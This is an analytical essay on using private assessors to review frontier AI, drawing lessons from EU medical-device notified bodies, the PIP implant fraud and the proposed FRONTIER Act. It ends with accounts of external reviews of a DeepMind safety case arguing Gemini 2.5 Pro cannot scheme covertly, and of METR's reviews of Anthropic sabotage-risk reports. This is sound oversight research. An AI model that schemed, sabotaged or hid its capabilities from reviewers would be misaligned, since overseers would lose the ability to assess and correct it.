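Governments supervise the notified bodies. Fimea's *Designation of notified bodies*, a guide from the Finnish medicines regulator, explains that authorities from three member states jointly evaluate each applicant, and a group formed by the Commission and the other member states gives final approval. The authority in the body's home country then inspects it at least once a year, rechecks some of its reviews, and can restrict or withdraw its designation. A notified body may not act as a consultant to the manufacturers it assesses, and its reviewers'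 pay may not depend on their verdicts. But the body depends on fees from the companies it judges, and experiments with auditors suggest that such dependence affects what auditors report.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed

The older rules also relied on private bodies, and they failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, began certifying PIP's quality system in 1997 and also examined the design of its implants. PIP's paperwork listed medical-grade silicone gel as the filling, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

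TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It announced every visit in advance, never looked at PIP's business records, and never had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the industrial gel from the auditors.

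French government inspectors found the gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. By then about 300,000 women around the world had received the implants. The company collapsed, and in 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland had approved the description of an implant, but most of the implants PIP made didn't match it. Something similar could happen with a frontier model without any fraud. A developer might loosen a safeguard after the assessors finish their tests, or give some customers a version that the assessors never saw. The safety case would still be good for the system the assessors tested, but those customers would be using a different one.

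### Schmitt and the French courts

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV's auditors had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes, they would have found that the company was not using the approved silicone.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court what the law had required of TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. However, the body had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the court also confirmed that notified bodies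 exist to protect the devices' end users. The court left national courts to decide whether those users could claim damages.

The ruling made a body's duty to investigate depend on the evidence it already had, but a body that never examines a manufacturer's records is less likely to find such evidence.

National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered the company to pay €60 million to about 20,000 other women. France's highest civil court revived the earlier case in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, eleven years after the inspectors discovered the gel.

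The current regulation requires several of the checks that Schmitt said were missing. Besides making unannounced visits, notified bodies must test samples of the product. For class III devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of material a manufacturer bought match the number of devices it made. PIP would have struggled to pass that check, because it had bought far too little approved gel for the implants it was selling.

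### A hip that did not exist

In 2012, two years after the PIP fraud came to light, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the system. They posed as representatives of a fictitious Chinese manufacturer that wanted approval for a new hip replacement. They had modelled the design on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled, and their documents showed that the new hip would release dangerous amounts of metal into the body. Some notified bodies were still willing to take the application, and one indicated that the design was acceptable.

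The reporters had no factory for anyone to audit, so they couldn't have obtained a certificate. Their test also doesn't show how the typical notified body behaved. But a manufacturer with a bad product needs only one lenient notified body, since a certificate from any of them lets it sell throughout the EU.

Suppose that a dangerous design had only a 2% chance of getting past any given body. Europe had around 80 of them at the time. If they made their mistakes independently, and the manufacturer could try them all, the chance that at least one would accept the design was

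1 − 0.98^80

or about 80%. With three bodies it would have been about 6%. (The 2% is invented. Real bodies differ in strictness, and a manufacturer that knew which were lenient would not need eighty attempts.)

The regulation now makes repeated applications harder. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application before a decision, the body must tell the other bodies. Any new application must disclose earlier withdrawals and refusals. Notified bodies must also record refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates in Eudamed, a shared EU database, although this part of the database only became compulsory in May 2026.

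A manufacturer can still apply to another notified body after a refusal. The second body may disagree with the first, but it has to know about the refusal when it decides, and the government inspectors who supervise it can see what it did. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a ban on second applications would let one mistaken reviewer keep a good device off the market across Europe.

The rules are weaker before a manufacturer applies. It can talk informally to several notified bodies about how much clinical evidence they would expect, then apply to the least demanding. It has nothing to disclose, because it has not withdrawn an application or been refused.

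### Too few reviewers

The new regulation raised the standard for both devices and notified bodies, and every body had to obtain a new designation. Only about 20 had one when the rules took effect in May 2021. These bodies had to assess new devices and reassess those approved under the old rules, which were covered by more than 20,000 certificates.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a series of surveys for the Commission, tracks the certification backlog. By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so hospitals risked losing products they used every day.

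The EU extended the deadline in March 2023. The European Parliament used an accelerated procedure, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Edges Closer To Adopting MDR Transition Proposal*. Most implants and other high-risk devices with old certificates may now stay on sale until the end of 2027, and lower-risk ones until the end of 2028, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and met other conditions. Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June 2024.

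The extension was probably unavoidable, and the older devices at least had a track record in patients. But it kept devices on sale that had passed only the looser review, while manufacturers with new and perhaps safer devices had to wait.

By the end of February 2026, the 52 notified bodies for medical devices had issued 18,010 certificates under the new rules. Certification is still slow. Among the bodies that had certified both a manufacturer's quality system and its product, as a class III implant requires, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract, 31% took 19 to 24 months, and 10% took longer. About a third of applicants had already waited more than two months for the contract.

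Notified bodies cause only part of the delay. Just 14 of the 52 bodies reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of an earlier survey in the same series, reported that a file spends 58% of the time with the manufacturer. So in an 18-month review, the notified body would have the file for about seven and a half months.

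The worst of the shortage may be over. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reported in May 2026 that the number of staff at notified bodies had fallen for the first time in more than a decade. RAPS also cited a study for the Commission which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules. Some of the queue therefore shortened because manufacturers dropped products, and the figures don't show whether those products were dangerous, unprofitable or merely old.

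### What a refusal usually means

Between their designation and the end of February 2026, the notified bodies received 31,902 applications and refused 989 of them, or about 3%. In the study by Leonard Sacks and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration turned down half of the new drugs on first submission.

The two rates aren't directly comparable. The European total includes undecided applications and 9,724 requests to change devices that already had certificates. Notified bodies have also changed how they count refusals, which lowered the running total from 1,157 to 918 in the autumn of 2025. The gap is still large, but the reasons for the refusals are more informative than the number of them.

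| Reason for refusing an application | Times given |
|---|---|
| Device outside the body's designation | 156 |
| Application incomplete | 131 |
| Other | 109 |
| Product wrongly classified | 85 |
| Body short of staff or other resources | 30 |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 13 |

A notified body can usually find the problems in the five named categories without deciding whether the device is safe. After five years of the stricter rules, the survey therefore records at most 109 applications refused because the device or the evidence for it was not good enough. That is the number of refusals marked "other", about a fifth of the total. Some bodies explained that category with phrases such as "requirements not met" and "unresolved non-conformities", but others used it for customers who had withdrawn or stopped replying, and one mentioned a difference of language.

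This is less alarming than it sounds, because a notified body that finds a gap in the evidence normally tells the manufacturer and waits for an answer. The manufacturer may run another test, strengthen a component or narrow the range of patients, and eventually get its certificate. If it can't answer, it may quietly withdraw. Notified bodies therefore reject devices mainly by delaying certification, and the long reviews probably include many rejections that never became formal refusals.

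A lenient body would produce much the same figures. To tell whether a body is lenient, one would need to know what manufacturers changed in response to reviewers' questions, which the survey doesn't cover. Anyone setting up private review for frontier AI could avoid this problem by having assessors record each serious objection and how the developer resolved it, along with the final verdict.

### The reform of December 2025

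On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the rules. An evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays in getting devices to patients, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the changes that have attracted the most attention. Some devices would move to a lower risk class, breakthrough devices would get special routes to approval, notified bodies would have predictable timelines, and manufacturers would no longer need a new certificate every five years.

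The last change would remove the expiry date, so a device would stay on the market unless the notified body decided to withdraw its certificate, rather than coming off the market unless the body renewed it. A doubtful reviewer may find it much easier to hold back a renewal than to start a withdrawal, which means taking a paying customer's product off the market. On the other hand, fully recertifying a device that has worked well for twenty years takes up reviewers' time that new devices need more.

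Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. Pharma Deutschland, a German industry association, welcomed the committee's text in its statement *MDR-Reform* and estimated potential savings of €3.3 billion a year. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for the reviews that testing companies sell. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a final law.

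### What carries over to frontier models

The procedural rules would transfer most easily to AI. A law on AI assessors could forbid parallel applications, make developers disclose earlier refusals, and require assessors to record the refusals they issue where officials and other assessors can see them. It could also copy the checks that followed PIP. An assessor could compare digital fingerprints of the model it tested and the model customers are using, much as an auditor compares a manufacturer's gel purchases with its implant sales. The fingerprint would cover only the weights, so the assessor would also need to run occasional unannounced tests of the safeguards around the model.

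Almost a third of applications to notified bodies concern changes to devices they have already certified, so reviewers can handle many changes. This partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's doubt that an approval system could keep up with constant modifications to AI models. But the reviews are slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a 13-month review would finish long after the developer had replaced the model.

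A handful of frontier AI developers might submit a few dozen safety cases a year, while notified bodies have received several thousand applications a year. With so few cases, one well-staffed assessor could in principle review every frontier model, so developers couldn't shop around for a more lenient one. But an assessor with five possible customers can hardly afford to lose one, whereas a large notified body can refuse a hip manufacturer with little effect on its income. Reviewers also learn more slowly when they see few cases. A reviewer who has seen two hundred hip replacements knows where they tend to fail, and no one has comparable experience of safety cases for frontier AI.

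Medical devices differ from frontier AI most in their standards. Engineers have agreed on how to simulate years of walking on an artificial hip and measure the wear, and surgeons have decades of records on how often hips fail. The notified body still has to exercise judgement, especially about clinical evidence, but it mostly checks whether a product meets requirements that other people wrote. Frontier AI has neither agreed tests nor an agreed limit on risk, so a private assessor with a veto would have to choose the limit itself. Europe has never asked its notified bodies to make a decision like that, and there is little reason to think a testing company should make it for the public. A public authority would have to set the limit before private assessors could judge frontier models.

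Medical devices and frontier AI models also differ in whom they put at risk. A patient with a bad hip stands to gain from a new one and can discuss the dangers with a surgeon beforehand. The benefits and harms fall largely on the same person, so a trial can measure both. A trial among a frontier model's users would miss the harm to people who don't use it.

Injured patients also help reveal a reviewer's mistakes. Surgeons could see that PIP's implants were rupturing and knew which company had made them, and Schmitt knew which notified body to sue. Victims of a cyberattack may not know which AI model the attacker used, so they could seldom trace the harm to the model's assessor.

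## Should licensed private verifiers judge frontier models?

Several American proposals would have the government set a safety standard and license private organisations to check whether frontier developers meet it. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs), or verifiers. The main proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would give verifiers access to almost everything inside the largest developers but let the developers decide whether to release a model.

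### Regulatory markets and private governance

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that existing ways of governing AI have two weaknesses. Legislators and agencies have trouble turning broad legal duties into technical requirements, especially when the technology changes faster than they can write them. Industry bodies can write the requirements, but then private companies decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that belongs to voters.

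Hadfield and Clark would split the work. The government would set an outcome, for example a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve this outcome, and every bank would have to hire one. The regulators would compete for customers, which should push them to develop better methods, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. They could also write rules for their customers and penalise those that broke them. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.)

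*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), proposes a voluntary version. Private bodies would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, and the law would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball would have these bodies assess the whole company, because developers change their models almost weekly and their internal practices matter too. This avoids much of the difficulty that Carpenter and Ezell found in defining the product, but it doesn't settle whether a company's next model should go on sale.

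Setting an outcome works for bank fraud because fraud is common enough to measure. Nobody can grade a verifier of frontier models by counting catastrophes. Suppose a careful verifier's customers have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a careless verifier's customers have a 1% chance. The chances that each verifier has a clean record after five years are

0.999^5 ≈ 99.5% and 0.99^5 ≈ 95.1%

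so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. The government would have to judge verifiers by near misses, such as stolen model weights, or by examining their methods. That takes the technical skill that the private regulators were supposed to supply.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Such a company would need a verifier if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion but had no revenue would therefore not need one, however capable its model. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

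A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrections, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

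The developer would then choose a licensed verifier and presumably pay for it, though the bill doesn't specify who pays. For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. It has no such rule for verifiers and leaves their funding and conflicts of interest to later regulations.

A developer would have to give verifiers unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request. The review would cover models used internally as well as those on sale. The developer could impose reasonable security measures, but verifiers would have to describe any material limit on their access in their reports.

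The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days.

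Fathom, the nonprofit that has campaigned hardest for verifiers, compared verification to an independent crash test in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The comparison oversells the bill, which mainly has verifiers assess how well a company manages risk. The verifiers' plans and the regulations would determine how much they test the models themselves.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

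The bill does set a standard for verifiers. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As in Anthropic's October draft, a catastrophe means more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion of damage. The standard is close to the rule that release is worthwhile when p × H < B, but with society's costs and benefits instead of the company's.

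Congress would set the limit, but the verifier would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Two honest verifiers could easily reach estimates on opposite sides of the limit, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

The test could also allow a very useful model to pose risks that are cheap to avoid. Suppose a model has benefits of $50 billion and an expected harm of $10 billion, and a $100 million safeguard would remove most of the harm. Read literally, the bill doesn't require the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable would require it.

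### Finding fault without refusing

Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence, or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed the standard, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. Verifiers could therefore protect themselves by reporting problems, which should offset some of the pressure to please their customers but might also encourage them to pad their reports with minor warnings.

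A verifier would have little else to lose, because the bill would make it immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Showing that the verifier was careless would not be enough, whereas Elisabeth Schmitt could at least ask a court whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless with her breast implants.

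If a verifier decided that a model's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Only the secretary could then suspend the model, by emergency order. For any lesser failing, the verifier could only report. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for not answering a report or for misrepresenting its answer, but it sets no fine for an honest answer that the verifier considers inadequate. (Regulations could specify when corrections become mandatory, though it is unclear whether these would bind developers or only verifiers.)

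Suppose a verifier found that a developer had given its model too few attempts at each hacking exercise. The verifier would record the weakness and recommend new tests, but the developer could launch the model anyway and say it would run the tests afterwards. The verifier would have three of the five powers. It could see the safety case, criticise it in private and object in public through the published report, but it could not delay or block a release.

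Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The bill has made little progress. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Other AI bills had stalled too. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

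Verification would also start slowly after enactment. The office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it had licensed a verifier with spare capacity, developers would have up to a year to hire one, but if it never did, their duty to hire would never begin. Even if the office met its deadline and granted a licence the same day, hiring could take until about eighteen months after enactment.

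### Certificates that count in court

State proposals have relied more on liability. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes California's SB 813, which failed this session. The bill would have shielded developers from tort liability (being sued for causing harm) if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. Connecticut enacted a milder version in spring 2026. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot, and a certificate from one would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

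An opt-in system follows the original design more closely than the FRONTIER Act does. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in partly for the legal clarity that comes with passing. If a verifier refuses to certify a model, the developer loses its legal protection but can still release. If releasing without a certificate adds $300 million in expected lawsuit costs, and waiting three months for a certificate would cost $1 billion in sales, the developer will release.

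A worse flaw of a full shield is that, if a verifier is lenient, the public loses the deterrent effect of lawsuits and gets little scrutiny in return. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still look at what the company did. The FRONTIER Act also avoids this problem because it shields only verifiers from lawsuits, not developers.

The federal bill would override some state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is aimed at. Connecticut's pilot might survive, because it appears to impose no duty on a developer that doesn't want a certificate.

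### How sure can a verifier be?

A certificate means little unless readers know how thoroughly the verifier checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how thorough a check was. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Approximate cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and limited private information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
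| 2 | Months; some access to the model's internals, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

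At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would mostly take the company's word for everything else. At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, check most or all of its safety case, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. That last check would catch the kind of mismatch that TÜV Rheinland missed at PIP.

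Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that companies could already achieve level 1 and could achieve level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Price is hardly an obstacle, because the FRONTIER Act would require only companies that have spent $10 billion to hire a verifier, and a $1 million audit would cost 0.01% of that.

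They also warn that an accurate audit of one system can lead to wrong conclusions about the company. The public version of a model may have good safeguards, for example, while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. The bill's broad access rights and its coverage of internal use address this well, and on paper they resemble level 3. But level 3 also requires that the auditor's pay come from someone other than the company under audit. The bill doesn't, so it would give auditors very deep access with much weaker guarantees of independence.

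Some of the proposal's backers have a stake in it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits. According to Fortune (2026), its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products. Their stake doesn't make the levels wrong, and the descriptions of the levels are unusually explicit about what each kind of audit can't detect.

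### Speed, skill and distance from politics

Speed is the strongest argument for private verifiers. A European notified body typically takes more than a year to certify a class III implant. A verifier already working inside a developer would know the developer's systems and staff, and could probably examine a new model in weeks. It could also update its tests without waiting for Congress, if its approved plan allowed it.

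Private verifiers could hire specialists at market salaries and, under the FRONTIER Act, subcontract parts of a review to experts in, say, biological weapons. But the government would also need experts, to judge the plans verifiers submit for a licence. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line among its definitions. It provides no budget and no special power to hire technical staff, and the only fees it allows cover the cost of keeping a register of developers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the usual scale. Without enough money or expertise, the office might approve plans it couldn't evaluate, or take so long over them that few verifiers got licences.

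The bill also insulates verifiers from politics less than its supporters suggest. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without Senate confirmation, and the Under Secretary could revoke any verifier's licence. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model without waiting for a verifier's referral. Still, a verifier's report would have been useful in the dispute over Fable 5, when officials published no analysis of the model. It would have given both sides a detailed assessment by someone who worked for neither the White House nor Amazon.

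AI Frontiers mainly objects that developers would choose and usually pay their own verifiers. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report yearly on the verifiers' independence, so its sponsors are aware of the danger, but a report would come after the harm. The bill also lacks an equivalent of the European rule requiring manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals, so a developer could replace a critical verifier when the contract ended. Regulations might close this gap.

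Under the bill, nobody would have to decide whether a model should be released, as Sexton complained. Congress could fix this by barring release while the verifier's latest opinion was that the safeguards were inadequate, unless the Under Secretary overruled it. The verifier would then have a veto, and a public official would be answerable for any exception. Because developers would then gain much more from choosing their own verifier, Congress would first have to take that choice away from them.

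### Insurers as reviewers

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $10 billion and misses a fault that raises the yearly chance of a full payout from 0.5% to 1%. The mistake costs the insurer an expected $50 million a year. A verifier that was paid $1 million for the same review would risk only its future fees and its licence.

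If the law required insurance, a refusal by every insurer would work as a veto. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian crude. Insurers can also raise safety standards. In 1896, fire insurers founded the association that drafts many American fire codes.

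Fire insurers could learn from many past fires. By contrast, CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. Insurers don't know how large the losses could be or how often they will occur, and they can't see how their customers use and control AI. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. Much of this caution is about ordinary lawsuits, such as copyright suits. Catastrophes would be even harder to insure, because one model's failure could produce thousands of claims at once.

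Compulsory insurance would improve the reviewer's motives more than its knowledge, because past experience would be little help in setting a premium. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 45%, there would be a 5% chance of five years without one (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Five clean years would therefore be at least weakly consistent with almost any lower risk, and the break-even yearly premium for $10 billion of cover could be anything from almost nothing to $4.5 billion. To narrow that range, an insurer would have to assess the model with the same immature tests that a verifier would use.

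An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit, so an insurer with a $10 billion policy loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. It would break even on a 1% chance of disaster by charging a $100 million premium, while the public would face an expected loss of up to $10 billion. It could also accept a higher risk for a higher premium, and a company earning tens of billions of dollars a year could afford to pay it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil acknowledged that no plausible policy could pay for the deaths of a million people.

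More money could come from bond investors or governments. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout (2024) points out that governments have acted as insurers of last resort for terrorism and nuclear accidents, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI. However, bond buyers would have the same trouble estimating the risk, and a government backstop would leave taxpayers to pay for the worst disasters.

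Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance also depends on liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if victims can't sue a developer, its insurer has little reason to care about safety. A state that adopted a liability shield like SB 813's would undermine any insurance requirement it passed later.

Other developers might be the best-informed insurers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes, which might lead them to set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The developers would know where models tend to fail and have money at stake. But they would be judging their competitors, and might prefer to agree on a lax standard that suited them all.

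Insurers and verifiers could work together. CSIS recommends licensing verifiers because they could supply information that insurers lack. If the insurer chose and paid the verifier, the developer could no longer pick a lenient one, and the insurer would want to hear about problems before signing the policy. But the insurer could respond to bad news by raising the premium, so a public authority would still have to refuse risks that a developer could afford to insure but the public should not bear.

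## Who has the skill to judge a safety case?

Whoever holds a veto over frontier models, whether an official, a private verifier or an insurer, must be able to find the weak step in an argument that the developer's own experts wrote. Few outsiders have tried. The best evidence of the skill required comes from two groups of reviewers. A part-time team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

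### Six reviewers and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to scheme, meaning that it could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running. The safety case then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

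*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed this safety case. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

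The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield devised with Rushby. Each member first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked its scope and logic, sketched the system DeepMind seemed to have in mind, and worked out how a model inside Google could cause harm. They also weighed the test results and wrote three countercases. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case.

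Some of the gaps the team found were undefined or unclear terms. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe, but a reviewer can't test a claim whose main term has no fixed meaning. The team therefore defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills 100 to 1,000 people or causes thousands of casualties. The safety case also covers "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and control of Search, Android and Gmail. It is also unclear whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and guardrails that staff would use with it.

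The first branch had a more serious gap. It depends on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that is true, an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short argument, which they considered an intuitive analogy, that oversight has so far stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

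They answered it by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. Knight's loss falls short of the team's own $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. DeepMind could reply that its premise was about sabotage, not mistakes, but a saboteur could make the same change and, if asked, call it a mistake. The CrowdStrike example therefore weakens the premise, though it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would do this.

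The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They found the same gap for situational awareness, and DeepMind had not proved that the model was trying its best. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence with the kind of measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. This made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the measure's output directly useful.

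The team praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. The team could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it only as research. It still applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the work was only research.

The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, and some had never worked on a safety case before. Much of what they found came from reading closely and knowing how accidents happen in other industries. Many nuclear and aviation engineers have both skills, which is encouraging for anyone recruiting reviewers. The team depended more on AI specialists to judge the tests.

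Because the reviewers lacked contact with DeepMind, they had to spend time working out hazards and system descriptions themselves, though DeepMind may already have had these on file. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the safety case and asked for the missing documents before going further.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much more contact with the company it reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview its staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised both reports during the reviews, and METR (2026) published separate assessments of the February and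 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report.

In February, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey about how people used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. In another review in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, before automating all of it. METR then wrote an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

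METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field.

METR judged the safety argument inadequate but the risk very low. It had no veto, so it did not have to choose which judgement to act on, as a reviewer with a veto would have. Under Britain's offshore rules, an inadequate case is reason enough to refuse, and a refusal here would have held back a model that METR thought posed very little risk of this kind. However, some of the evidence that reassured METR existed only because Anthropic had already released the model.

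### The review of October 2026

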